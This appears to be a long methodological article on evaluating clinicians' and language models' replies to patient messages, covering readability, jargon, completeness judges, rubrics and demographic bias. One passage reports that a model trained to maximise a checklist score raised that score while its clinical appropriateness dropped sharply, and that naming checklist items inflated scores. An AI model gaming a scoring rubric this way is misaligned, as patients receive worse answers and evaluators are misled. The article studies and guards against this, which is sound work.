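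The formula's result is less stable for short texts, because one unusual sentence can change it a lot. In *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents’ Use of Jargon*, Coleman and Lin (2026) therefore applied the formula only to portal messages of at least 100 words, which left 108 of their 421 messages.

Flesch-Kincaid scores agree poorly with readers' ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings. The best formula, Dale-Chall, reached 0.37, perhaps because it checks words against a list of familiar ones. Readers gave 4.05 out of 5 for ease to a summary that described acute respiratory distress syndrome as "a very serious lung disease", but most of the formulas put that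 summary at college level or above.

A readability formula is useful for catching very long sentences in a leaflet or discharge letter, but it is a poor way to decide whether a clinician or a model wrote the clearer portal reply.

### How hard model-written text is

In *The Biased Oracle*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote short speeches telling patients their diagnosis, from a prompt that asked for neither plain nor formal language. The speeches scored at roughly grade 9 to 13 across five readability formulas, well above the recommended level, although both models wrote more simply when the prompt described a less educated patient. Clinicians also exceed that level. The residents' messages in Coleman and Lin's study averaged grade 9.1.

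*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, on 50 questions from US government health websites and 50 that patients had sent to doctors online. The table gives average Flesch-Kincaid grades for answers to the website questions, where the "physician" answers are the websites' own.

| Writer and prompt | Grade |
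|---|---|
| Physician answers | 11.5 |
| GPT-5, "base" prompt | 16.9 |
| GPT-5, "empathy" prompt | 10.0 |
| GPT-5, rewriting the physician answer | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "base" prompt | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "empathy" prompt | 11.3 |

Barone and colleagues call the base prompt the models' default behaviour, but it included instructions to write in a "formal, scientific tone", in the third person and without lists. The grade 17 result therefore shows how GPT-5 writes when asked for formal, scientific text. The "empathy" prompt is also misnamed, because it hardly mentions feelings and instead specifies short sentences, common words and lower readability scores. The drop of almost seven grades shows that GPT-5 follows such instructions well, but provides little evidence about empathy.

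Even with that prompt, the text stayed far above sixth grade. On the patients' own questions, GPT-5's answers fell from grade 17.6 to 13.1, still a little harder than the doctors' 12.5. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, likewise found that models reliably made texts easier but often failed to reach a set grade, and that GPT-4 was not consistently better than GPT-3.5. Since the wording of a prompt can change a model's score by several grades, a comparison between a model and clinicians means little unless the prompt is reported.

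Patients in the study by Barone and colleagues also rated how easy each answer was to understand. On the online questions, they gave GPT-5's formal text 4.80 out of 5 and the doctors' answers 4.70, although the readability formula rated GPT-5's text about five grade levels harder. The ratings alone don't show whether the formula missed what made GPT-5's answers clear or patients felt they understood more than they did.

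Simplifying may also reduce accuracy. When GPT-5 rewrote the doctors' answers to those questions in plainer language, patients rated the result 4.98 for ease, but medical experts gave it 3.00 for accuracy, against 5.00 for the originals. The experts were few and disagreed widely, so the 3.00 is uncertain, but it still justifies a separate accuracy check alongside any score for plain language.

### Kinds of jargon

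Coleman and Lin believe their study is the first to count jargon in physicians' personal messages to patients. It covered 421 messages that nine first-year residents in Oregon wrote in the three months before and the three months after a training session on clear writing. Two coders sorted the jargon using categories from Pitt and Hendrickson's earlier scheme.

| Kind | Examples from the messages | Unexplained terms per 100 words before training |
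|---|---|---|
| Medical vernacular | chronic, imaging, referral | 2.8 |
| Technical terms | creatinine, palpitations, levothyroxine | 2.2 |
| Abbreviations | CBC, COPD, mg | 1.4 |
| Everyday words in a medical sense | positive, negative, stable, stool | 0.7 |

Everyday words used in a medical sense made up only a tenth of the total, but they may be the easiest to overlook. A patient who reads "creatinine" knows that they are missing something, but they may not realize this when they read that a scan was "negative". Before the training, the residents explained none of the 131 such terms that the coders found.

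After the training, the overall rate of unexplained terms fell from 7.2 to 6.3 per 100 words, while the average reading grade stayed at 9.1. The fall is only borderline significant and the study had no control group, so this is modest evidence that the training worked. The results do show that the reading grade can stay the same while the amount of jargon changes.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as jargon. Coleman and Lin found no validated way to separate familiar medical words from unfamiliar ones, so they counted them all, including "doctor", "lung" and "pill". A stricter list would give much lower numbers. The counts can therefore be used to compare sources scored by the same rule, but a hospital can't compare its own count with one that used a different rule.

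### Would a judge notice?

Training on large amounts of medical text could make a language model a poor judge of jargon. Because it can easily interpret "benign" or "MI", it may fail to flag them as hard for patients. It may accept a term because a definition follows, even if the definition doesn't help, as in "atrial fibrillation, a type of arrhythmia". It may also treat formal language as a sign of quality, and human experts may do the same. In Barone and colleagues' study, experts gave the government websites' answers full marks for style, but patients gave them 2.10 out of 5 for ease of understanding. A model tuned to match those experts' style scores would have learned to reward writing that patients found hard to understand.

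No published study appears to have tested a language-model judge on jargon in clinical conversation. The nearest test, in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026), used hospital notes. Two small models were each shown a term and its sentence, and asked whether a layperson would be unlikely to understand the term. Half the terms were jargon, so guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from 2024, got 58.8% right, and a version with extra medical training got 53.1%. Rewording the question or removing the instruction to act as a clinical assistant changed these figures by about two points at most.

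The same models did much better at choosing a term's meaning from five definitions, scoring 76% and 74%, compared with 20% for guessing. This gap is consistent with the concern that a model can define a term correctly without identifying it as one that patients don't know.

The two models erred in opposite directions. Where only the medical model was wrong, it had almost always called a plain word jargon (367 of 368 cases), including "vaccination" and "elevated". Where only the general model was wrong, it had almost always missed real jargon (196 of 197 cases), such as "dressings" for a wound and "compression" as a treatment for vein disease, both everyday words with a medical sense. So medical training made the model more likely to label plain words in clinical notes as jargon than to miss real jargon. Either tendency would be equally unhelpful in a judge.

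The scores may be unreliable because a program assigned the labels. Keng and Sun started from terms that medical annotators had marked as hard for patients, then relabelled a term as plain if its medical definition was close to an everyday dictionary definition. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be correct. The general model reached 74% on a parallel test of materials science terms, which were labelled in a different way. Both models are also small and dated, so a current large model may well do better.

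Older work compared models with lay readers directly. *Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes* (Lalor, Levy and colleagues, 2024) asked 270 people without medical jobs to mark the terms they could not define in 20 sentences from hospital records. *Large Language Model-based Role-Playing for Personalized Medical Jargon Extraction* (Lim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) then compared the majority's choices with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the F1 score, which is 100 when two lists match exactly and falls when a model lists too many terms or too few. GPT-4 with worked examples scored highest, at 51, about the same as the detector in *MedJEx* (Kwon, Yao and colleagues, 2022), which had learned from experts' labels on more than 18,000 sentences.

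In one sentence about a vein graft, ChatGPT identified ten terms, including "filling" and "technical defect", while most readers had marked only three, all anatomical, such as "distal anastomosis". The difference arose partly because the prompt asked for "medical terms", whereas the readers had marked words they did not know. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by describing the reader in the judge's prompt.

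Models look better when they rate a whole text. In Cachola and colleagues' study, five open models' ratings correlated with readers' ratings at 0.45 to 0.56, well above every formula. The best of three prompts told the judge to assume an adult reader, to give 1 to a text needing expert knowledge and 5 to one the general public could read, and not to use readability formulas. The researchers chose that prompt using the same 60 summaries, which may slightly inflate its results. Even at 0.56, the judge's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in the readers' ratings. The texts were also science summaries, far longer and more polished than most portal replies. A judge is therefore a better guide to general reading ease than Flesch-Kincaid, but its overall rating can't show which word a patient didn't understand.

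### Counting unexplained terms

A count is more useful than a clarity rating because a person can check every item counted. The procedure below borrows several rules from Coleman and Lin.

1. Write down what counts as jargon before scoring starts. The rule should cover drug names, abbreviations and everyday words in a medical sense, and say which common words to leave out.
2. Have the judge list every such term with the sentence it came from. A separate pass for words such as "positive", "negative" and "stable" makes it harder for the judge to skim over them.
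3. For each term, have the judge quote the words that explain it, or write "none". The explanation has to be in plain language and give the meaning that applies here.
4. Count each unexplained term once per reply, and treat a phrase such as "corticosteroid injection" as one term. A term that the writer explains only later still counts as unexplained.
5. Have a person go through a sample of replies without seeing the judge's list, to find terms it missed.

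The third rule is stricter than Coleman and Lin's. They accepted any attempt at an explanation, though they suspected that many did not help the patient.

Applied to the main medical terms in the nodule replies, and leaving out "scan", "cancer" and units, the count looks like this.

| Term | Clinician's reply | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | Unexplained | Explained: "a small spot of tissue in the lung" |
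| CT | Unexplained | Unexplained |
| Benign | Not used | Unexplained |
| Risk factors | Not used | Explained by examples: age and smoking history |
| Unexplained terms | 2 | 2 |

The word "nodule" counts as jargon here even though the patient used it first, because patients often copy a word from a report without knowing what it means. Some researchers would exclude a word that the patient introduced.

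Each reply contains two jargon terms. Per 100 words, the clinician's reply has six or seven and the model's has fewer than two, because the model's reply is several times as long. A writer can lower the rate by padding the reply, while a raw count penalizes replies that cover more material. Reporting both lets readers see when the result depends on length.

A count of jargon terms also treats every term as equally important. The patient asked whether the nodule is cancer, and the model's most direct answer is "Most small ones are benign", where the clinician wrote "not cancer". A patient who does not know the word "benign" would miss that answer, though the model's next sentence partly explains it. Any unexplained term that a patient needs in order to understand the diagnosis, the answer to their question or an instruction is worth marking and reporting separately.

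### Checking with lay readers

Clinicians often stand in for patients in this kind of check. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two radiology fellows each rated 500 summaries that models wrote for patients. Specialists can tell whether a summary is accurate, but because they know the terms, they may be as likely as an automated judge to overlook jargon that patients wouldn't understand.

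Lay readers also vary widely. In Lalor and colleagues' study, individual readers marked from 1.2% to 57.5% of 325 candidate terms, with an average of 25.6%. Six experts, asked to predict which terms laypeople would not know, marked 59%. This was more than twice the readers' average, but close to the share of terms that at least 3 of the 270 readers had marked. Whether a word counts as jargon therefore depends on how many patients a hospital is willing to let it confuse.

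Small panels can miss terms that only a minority of patients find difficult. If one patient in ten does not know a word, there is a 59% chance that everyone on a panel of five will know it (0.9^5). With 20 readers, the chance falls to 12%. Because panels are expensive, it makes sense to reserve them for terms that recur across many replies or convey an instruction.

The task given to readers matters as much as the number of readers. Coleman and Lin cite research in which patients said they knew a medical word but understood it poorly, so asking "Do you know this word?" will miss some misunderstandings, especially of words like "positive". Asking readers to explain in their own words what "benign" means in the message is a harder test.

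Ratings of clarity have the same weakness. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, 13 assessors, 11 of them laypeople, found the model's summaries of medical evidence more readable than the human ones, but the study did not test what they had understood. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025) did test comprehension. According to *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), their readers rated human and model summaries about equally but understood the human ones better. Ratings alone would have missed that difference.

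A hospital could copy the design of Chan and colleagues' study on a smaller scale. Fifty people with no medical background each read six summaries. Experts had written the first three, and for these the readers began by saying how familiar they were with the key terms. After every summary, they answered comprehension questions with several possible right answers and then rated its clarity. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and three medical annotators chose which to keep.

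For the other three summaries, readers first asked questions of a chatbot built on GPT-5.2, which then wrote a personalized version for them. Readers understood the personalized summaries better and rated them higher. The text may not explain all of the improvement, because readers had already discussed the topic with the chatbot and always saw the personalized summaries second. A hospital comparing two sources would do better to give each reader only the message and to assign the versions at random.

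For the nodule replies, the questions could be as plain as "What did the scan find?" and "Does this message say you have cancer?" If readers get one wrong because of a word the judge passed, that word goes on the list of terms to count, and the judge rescores every reply from all sources with the longer list.

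## Scoring appropriateness and completeness

A judge can find an expression of concern or an unexplained abbreviation by reading the reply, but appropriateness also depends on facts outside it. For example, "We will repeat the CT in 6 to 12 months" may suit a healthy patient but be too slow for one with a history of cancer, and the judge cannot tell from the sentence which patient it is for.

Completeness is the part of appropriateness that concerns omissions. A judge can check a false statement on the page, but to notice an omission, the judge has to know what belongs in the reply and then decide whether the gap matters to this patient. Omissions can also do the most harm. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 physicians marked the likely benefit or harm of possible actions in 100 real consultations between doctors. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe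 errors in language models' advice on these cases.

Physicians often disagree about what an answer needs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians who checked the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Most of the disagreement had no identifiable cause, but an evaluator can remove some of it by giving both the raters and the judge the relevant facts from the patient's record.

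### Telling complete answers from incomplete ones

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of judges on completeness. They call an answer incomplete if it leaves out information whose absence could harm the patient. Their judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B (a Llama model with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini (released in 2025).

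Each judge used three rubrics. The simplest was a three-point scale for whether the answer omitted anything it should have included. The second had five points, from an answer with a critical omission to one that also anticipates later problems. The third was a checklist written for each question.

The answers came from two datasets. MedExpert has 540 answers by five models to 108 questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed each answer's omissions and rated their severity, and 34% of the answers had an omission worse than mild. The researchers also used 1,281 "ideal" answers that come with the HealthBench test. They counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria clinicians had written for that question. By this rule, 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete, so the rule is probably too strict to single out unsafe answers.

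The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Imagine drawing one incomplete and one complete answer at random:

AUC = chance that the incomplete answer scores lower + half the chance of a tie

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the judge always scores the incomplete answer lower. The judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench, apart from one result that the researchers excluded as circular. GPT-5 Mini did best, with the five-point rubric. Biomedical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage over Llama. Clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judge would have saved them almost no work.

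OpenBioLLM looks much better in an earlier study, *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025), where it matched the human label for missing content 89% of the time, compared with 13% for Mixtral, another open model. But they warn that their labels were highly skewed, and a judge that passes every answer can match most such labels and still have an AUC of only 0.5.

### A higher F1 from a lower bar

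DeLucia and colleagues also tried adding examples scored by clinicians to the prompt, along with an instruction to search actively for missing information. This greatly improved the judges' F1 scores but hardly changed their AUC. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly incomplete, with recall, the share of incomplete answers that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

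F1 can rise even when the judge gets no better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones. Suppose a judge gives five incomplete answers scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and five complete answers scores of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. Its AUC is 0.58. The evaluator still has to choose a cutoff score for counting an answer as incomplete.

| Flag answers scoring | Incomplete answers flagged | Complete answers flagged | F1 |
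|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.29 |
| 3 or less | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.60 |
| 4 or less | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.67 |

F1 more than doubles although no score has changed, and it is highest when the judge flags everything. Examples in a prompt can have the same effect by lowering the judge's scores for all answers. With the five-point rubric on HealthBench, they raised Llama's recall from 0.27 to 0.68 and its F1 from 0.42 to 0.75, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. In the one clear exception, Llama's AUC on HealthBench rose from 0.53 to 0.63 with the three-point rubric, perhaps because without examples it had passed nearly every answer.

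The F1 scores look even weaker compared with a judge that flags every answer. On HealthBench, where 77% of answers count as incomplete, such a judge would score 0.87, while the best real judge scored 0.83, again excluding the circular result. On MedExpert, flagging every answer would score 0.51, and the best real judge scored 0.52.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also correctly rate an answer as incomplete for the wrong reason. DeLucia and colleagues looked at answers that were incomplete according to both the judge and the reference, and compared the omissions listed in each. The judge identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in 24.6% of cases, some in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%.

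One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge objected that it did not list warning signs, such as painful contractions, or conditions that make lifting unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. An agreement rate counts this as agreement because both objected. But a hospital that used the judge's reasons to revise the answer would make it longer and still leave out the clinician's warning.

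Two errors were most common when the judges and the clinician disagreed. Judges that wrongly called an answer incomplete had most often flagged a gap the clinician considered unimportant (50% to 81% of such errors, depending on the rubric). Judges that wrongly called an answer complete had most often missed the omission that worried the clinician (49% to 77%). Adding examples to the three-point rubric cut these misses from 77% to 50% of the answers wrongly called complete, but the share in which the judge identified the gap and rated it minor rose by 27 percentage points. The examples helped the judge detect more gaps but did not help it identify which ones were dangerous.

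GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, sorted all these reasons into categories. Two of the researchers labelled ten examples to guide it, which is weak support for the exact percentages. The broad pattern is more believable because it is consistent with the low AUC.

### Circular reference ratings

On HealthBench, judges using the clinicians' own checklists had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, by far the best result in the study. DeLucia and colleagues left it out of their conclusions because a model had helped make the reference ratings.

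Clinicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but the data did not include verdicts on whether each ideal answer met them, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 supply those verdicts. They then gave the same criteria and answers to the three judges and measured how closely the judges' verdicts matched GPT-4.1's. A high score therefore shows that the judges apply a checklist much as GPT-4.1 does, but it is weak evidence that they apply it as a clinician would.

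Suppose the checklist requires a definite follow-up plan, and GPT-4.1 accepts the model's nodule reply because it mentions that the care team "may recommend" a scan. A second model that makes the same mistake matches the reference and counts as correct, while a judge that marks the plan as missing counts as wrong. The second model therefore appears more accurate the more scoring tendencies it shares with GPT-4.1.

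The high AUC may be partly deserved, since checking an answer against a list is easier than working out what is missing, but the design cannot separate that effect from shared error. GPT-4.1's verdicts also underlie the other HealthBench results, including the top AUC of 0.66, although the judges there used different rubrics. DeLucia and colleagues report an F1 of 0.79 for GPT-4.1 against clinicians, and Borgohain and Mariathas report 0.71, so by either figure it was an imperfect substitute for them. Avoiding the problem requires clinicians to decide whether each reply meets each item without seeing any model's verdict. An unusually high published agreement figure is a reason to check who applied the criteria as well as who wrote them.

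### How style can pass for completeness

DeLucia and colleagues did not vary the style of the answers or compare clinicians with models, so their results do not show whether a judge's errors would favour clinicians or models. Other work suggests that such errors often favour models.

Longer answers tend to score higher. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same cases. Scores rose by 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of that gain comes from useful content. On HealthBench Professional, a related test built on clinicians' chats, *MDIA* (2026) reports an average of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters and 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, because the short ones left out expected items. Clinicians usually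 write much less than that. The experts who answered the questions in *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical models.

HealthBench Professional corrects for length with a formula given in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026):

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

The length correction is too small to matter for portal messages. The model's nodule reply is about 500 characters longer than the clinician's, which would lower its score by 1.5 points out of 100. Covering one more item on a checklist of five equal items would raise the score by 20 points.

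Warnings and referrals can also earn more credit than they deserve. DeLucia and colleagues found cases in which a judge accepted a general "consult your doctor" in place of the specific advice the clinician wanted. The wording of a rubric can cause the same error. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) scored harm from omissions in models' answers to difficult cases, such as a patient running out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6, which had to check each critical action, found omission harm in 551 answers. Gemini 3 Flash, using a general scale from 0 to 4, found none in 477 of those 551.

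Two physicians using Gemini's scale agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so careless scoring alone does not explain its results. Gringras traces the gap to the rubric, under which a refusal that directs the patient to usable help could score no worse than 1. Physicians graded only seven of the answers that Opus scored, so its scores may have been too strict. Even so, an evaluator who wants answers to give a specific instruction has to write an item that a referral cannot satisfy.

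The clearest evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which changed one feature at a time in a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them with a checklist whose item scores are added up. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the score by about one point, so the scoring barely detected either serious fault.

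A confident tone may similarly be mistaken for competence. Tripathi and colleagues found that rewriting answers to sound confident, without changing any facts, reversed many preferences. However, their study used general questions and did not ask about completeness.

In the nodule case, a judge looking for gaps in the clinician's reply could object that it doesn't define a nodule, discuss risk factors or mention chest pain. It does omit these, but the patient can act safely without them. The same judge might pass the model's reply, which covers all three and mentions follow-up, even though it leaves out whether anyone will book a scan, and a missed scan is the most likely cause of harm. The unnecessary objections would lower the clinician's score and the undetected omission would raise the model's, so both errors would favor the model.

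### Better results with itemised rubrics

Language-model judges do much better when they are told what to look for. Nolan and Burke gave GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro a list of items for each part of a chest-pain interview. The table gives each model's agreement with the physician, with 95% intervals. Kappa measures agreement on individual marks, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on students' total scores.

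| Comparison | History-taking, 55 items | Assessment, plan and counselling, 19 items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and physician, kappa | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) | 0.62 (0.51–0.74) |
| Gemini 3 Pro and physician, kappa | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) | 0.64 (0.53–0.75) |
| The two models, kappa | 0.84 (0.80–0.89) | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) |
| GPT-4o and physician, ICC | 0.94 (0.82–0.98) | 0.61 (0.13–0.86) |
| Gemini 3 Pro and physician, ICC | 0.93 (0.78–0.98) | 0.83 (0.47–0.94) |

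Agreement is lower on items that take more interpretation, such as whether a student communicated a plan, than on nearly factual ones, such as whether the student asked about smoking. On the more interpretive items, the models agreed with each other somewhat more than with the physician, which could reflect shared tendencies, though the intervals overlap. The models also credited students with slightly more items than the physician did (an average of 14 of 19, compared with 13), a small sign of leniency.

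Twelve encounters are enough to show that these models can find listed items in a careful transcript of one chest-pain case, but too few to establish how well a model ranks students on counselling. An ICC interval from 0.13 to 0.86 runs from near-useless to good, and GPT-4o's ICC ranged from 0.41 to 0.70 depending on which student was left out. The 228 marks for the second part do not solve this problem, because they come from the same 12 students. The rubric measured only whether information was present, not how well the student explained it. All the speakers were human, so the study also cannot show whether a judge favours model-written text.

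Zhao and colleagues found similar agreement in a larger test. Physicians wrote weighted items for cases built from laboratory reports, and an automated grader marked one model's answers to 159 of the cases. Over 1,296 marks, the grader's kappa with the majority verdict of three physicians was 0.86. Agreement was lowest, at 0.70, on whether the answer had applied the medical evidence correctly to the patient. The physicians found this hardest too, with individual kappas of 0.48 to 0.69. These were Chinese laboratory cases, so the result supports itemised scoring more than it supports any automated judge of patient messages.

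### Writing the rubric

Clinicians who know the case are the best people to write the rubric items. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 encounters, with a median of five items per rubric. The rubrics were for scoring clinical notes, but the method would suit patient messages. The lead author works for the company whose software wrote the notes. Each clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes. The team then accepted the rubric only if, over three runs of the judge, the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

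Two reasonable rubrics can pass this test and still rank notes differently. When two clinicians each wrote an accepted rubric for the same encounter, the rankings agreed only moderately (Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.43). Having two clinicians agree on the items is therefore safer than relying on one.

Models can write rubric items far more cheaply, but their items cannot fully replace those written by experts. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), a model edited answers to 105 HealthBench questions until they met every item in a model-written rubric. At best, the edited answers gained 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed. When answers were instead edited to fail every model-written item, they lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. Model-written items may therefore help to detect when replies have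 got worse, but a high score on them does not mean that a reply contains what clinicians want.

The items also need weights that reflect the harm an omission could do. *WHBench* deducts five points for failing one safety criterion and one point for poor formatting. Even with weights, a reply can make up for a dangerous omission by collecting easy points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows this with a model trained to maximise its total score on a checklist. Training raised that score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the model's score on separate physician-written criteria for appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Changing the weights did not help (25.3). Giving credit only when a whole group of related criteria was met raised the appropriateness score to 34.9, still well below the original 54.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring, so these figures also depend on a model's judgement.

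Finally, a rubric needs items that deduct points for needless content, since otherwise a writer loses nothing by adding more. Shah and colleagues required every rubric to include an item against repeating what the chart already said. In the controlled edits, adding needless content raised scores by 0.3 points without a clause that cancelled credit for harmful additions, and lowered them by 5.8 points with it.

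A rubric for the nodule message could combine these features. The weights are invented.

| Item | Points | Clinician's reply | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the clinic will repeat the CT, and when (required) | 5 | Yes | No |
| Says how likely cancer is, without ruling it out | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that should prompt a call | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what a nodule is | 1 | No | Yes |
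| Recommends a test or referral this patient does not need | −3 | No | No |
| Gives general information in place of a decision about this patient | −1 | No | Yes: "The timing depends on your age" |
| Total out of 11 | | 10 | 5 |

With equal weights and no deductions, the replies would tie at three items each. But the model's reply misses the first item, which is required, so it fails whatever its total. Adding reassurance or listing more symptoms would not change that. The result depends heavily on the weights and on which item is required, so clinicians should set both before reading either reply.

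## Checking patient groups and languages

Suppose a judge scores a model's replies to many messages like the nodule one, and the average is 4.3 for patients who left school at 18 but 3.9 for patients with medical degrees. The model may have written colder replies to the second group. The judge may also have scored equally good replies differently because of the words "medical degree". Or the two groups may need different replies. A radiologist already knows what a nodule is, so leaving out the definition does no harm, but a judge following a fixed rubric would still deduct a point.

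### Separating the three explanations

A description swap tests the judge for bias by changing only the patient description given to the judge and scoring the same reply again. A score gap between two patient groups, like a gap between two sources, combines a difference in quality with a difference in the judge's bias. If the reply is identical and both patients need the same thing, its quality is the same for both, so any gap comes from the judge's bias, apart from random error. In the nodule case, changing "a 58-year-old man" to "a 58-year-old woman" leaves the patient's needs the same, but changing "never smoked" to "heavy smoker" can alter the follow-up the patient needs. Education is a less clear case, so clinicians should decide before scoring whether it ought to affect the score.

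An evaluator can test whether the replies themselves differ by changing the description that the writer sees and hiding it from the judge. Researchers have often tested models' medical answers in a similar way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to unchanged clinical facts altered 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. The rate varied greatly between models, and the descriptions were deliberately artificial. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists many other audits of clinical models. These largely agree that the models are biased, but they measure different things. A hospital therefore has to test its own model on its own task.

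Evaluators can also use crossed judges, where two judges score the same replies. The evaluator measures the gap in scores between groups for each judge, then subtracts one gap from the other. This again removes any real difference in quality between the groups' replies. If the gaps differ by more than random error would explain, at least one judge is biased. If they don't, both judges may be fair or they may share a bias.

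### What crossed judges found

*The Biased Oracle* had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each write a short speech for each of 156 descriptions of a patient receiving a diagnosis. Each model then judged all 312 speeches, its own and the other model's. The descriptions varied the patient's age, gender, education, region (European, African or Asian) and illness. The table shows gaps in affective empathy on the three-point scale, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

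| Writer | Judge | High school or less, minus medical degree | Youngest and oldest, minus middle-aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 | 0.46* | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o | 0.50* | 0.26* |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.30* | 0.26* |

Both judges scored Claude's speeches as less warm towards patients with medical degrees, and the gaps in their scores differ by only 0.04. That suggests a real difference in the speeches, unless the judges share a bias. On GPT-4o's speeches, the judges' gaps differ by 0.22. A rough calculation from the published variances puts that difference just short of statistical significance. If GPT-4o as a judge favoured less educated patients, a similar disagreement should have appeared on Claude's speeches.

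Whether the difference in warmth is unfair depends on what patients need. A doctor with pancreatic cancer presumably needs as much comfort as anyone else. Adjusting the difficulty of the text to the patient's education is easier to defend. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level of Claude's speeches rose from 6.8 for the least educated patients to 12.1 for those with medical degrees, and that of GPT-4o's speeches rose from 8.3 to 11.2.

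The age pattern was significant only when GPT-4o was the judge, and the researchers attribute it to that judge. The design makes this hard to confirm, because every child in the study had obesity and the lowest level of education, and every patient with Alzheimer's disease was 70 or 85. Some of the apparent age effect could come from the illness.

The largest gaps were between illnesses. Both judges scored Claude's speeches about heart disease 0.67 points below its highest-scoring speeches, which were about Alzheimer's disease when GPT-4o judged and pancreatic cancer when Claude judged. Both judges scored GPT-4o's speeches about Alzheimer's disease highest, but GPT-4o scored those about heart disease lowest and Claude scored those about obesity lowest. The prompts described Alzheimer's disease as incurable and heart disease as manageable, so more sympathy in the speeches about Alzheimer's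 disease may be appropriate.

Neither judge's scores differed significantly by gender or region. The gaps between women and men in affective empathy were below 0.1 points. Cognitive empathy scores were similar for almost everyone, but most were close to the maximum of 3, which left little room for differences.

The judges agreed weakly on individual speeches. Their affective empathy scores had a correlation of 0.46 on Claude's speeches and 0.28 on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o gave its own speeches an average of 2.68 and Claude's 2.35, which the researchers call self-inflation. However, Claude also scored GPT-4o's speeches higher than its own, by 2.34 to 2.08. Most of GPT-4o's 0.33-point gap may therefore exist because its speeches were warmer, leaving less than 0.1 of a point as possible self-preference.

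Four members of the research team then rated some of GPT-4o's speeches. GPT-4o's scores were significantly higher than theirs in all four patient groups tested, while Claude's scores were not. GPT-4o therefore rated its own speeches leniently, but because the team rated none of Claude's speeches, it is unclear whether GPT-4o favors its own text or is lenient in general.

The human raters also found speeches to African women less affectively empathetic than speeches to European women (p = 0.029). Neither judge's scores differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers conclude that the judges had limited sensitivity to the bias. The evidence for this is thin because there were only 10 speeches per group, and both judges' scores differed in the same direction as the humans' (p = 0.138 for GPT-4o and 0.075 for Claude). The raters had also seen the prompts, which named the patient's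 region, and this could have influenced their scores.

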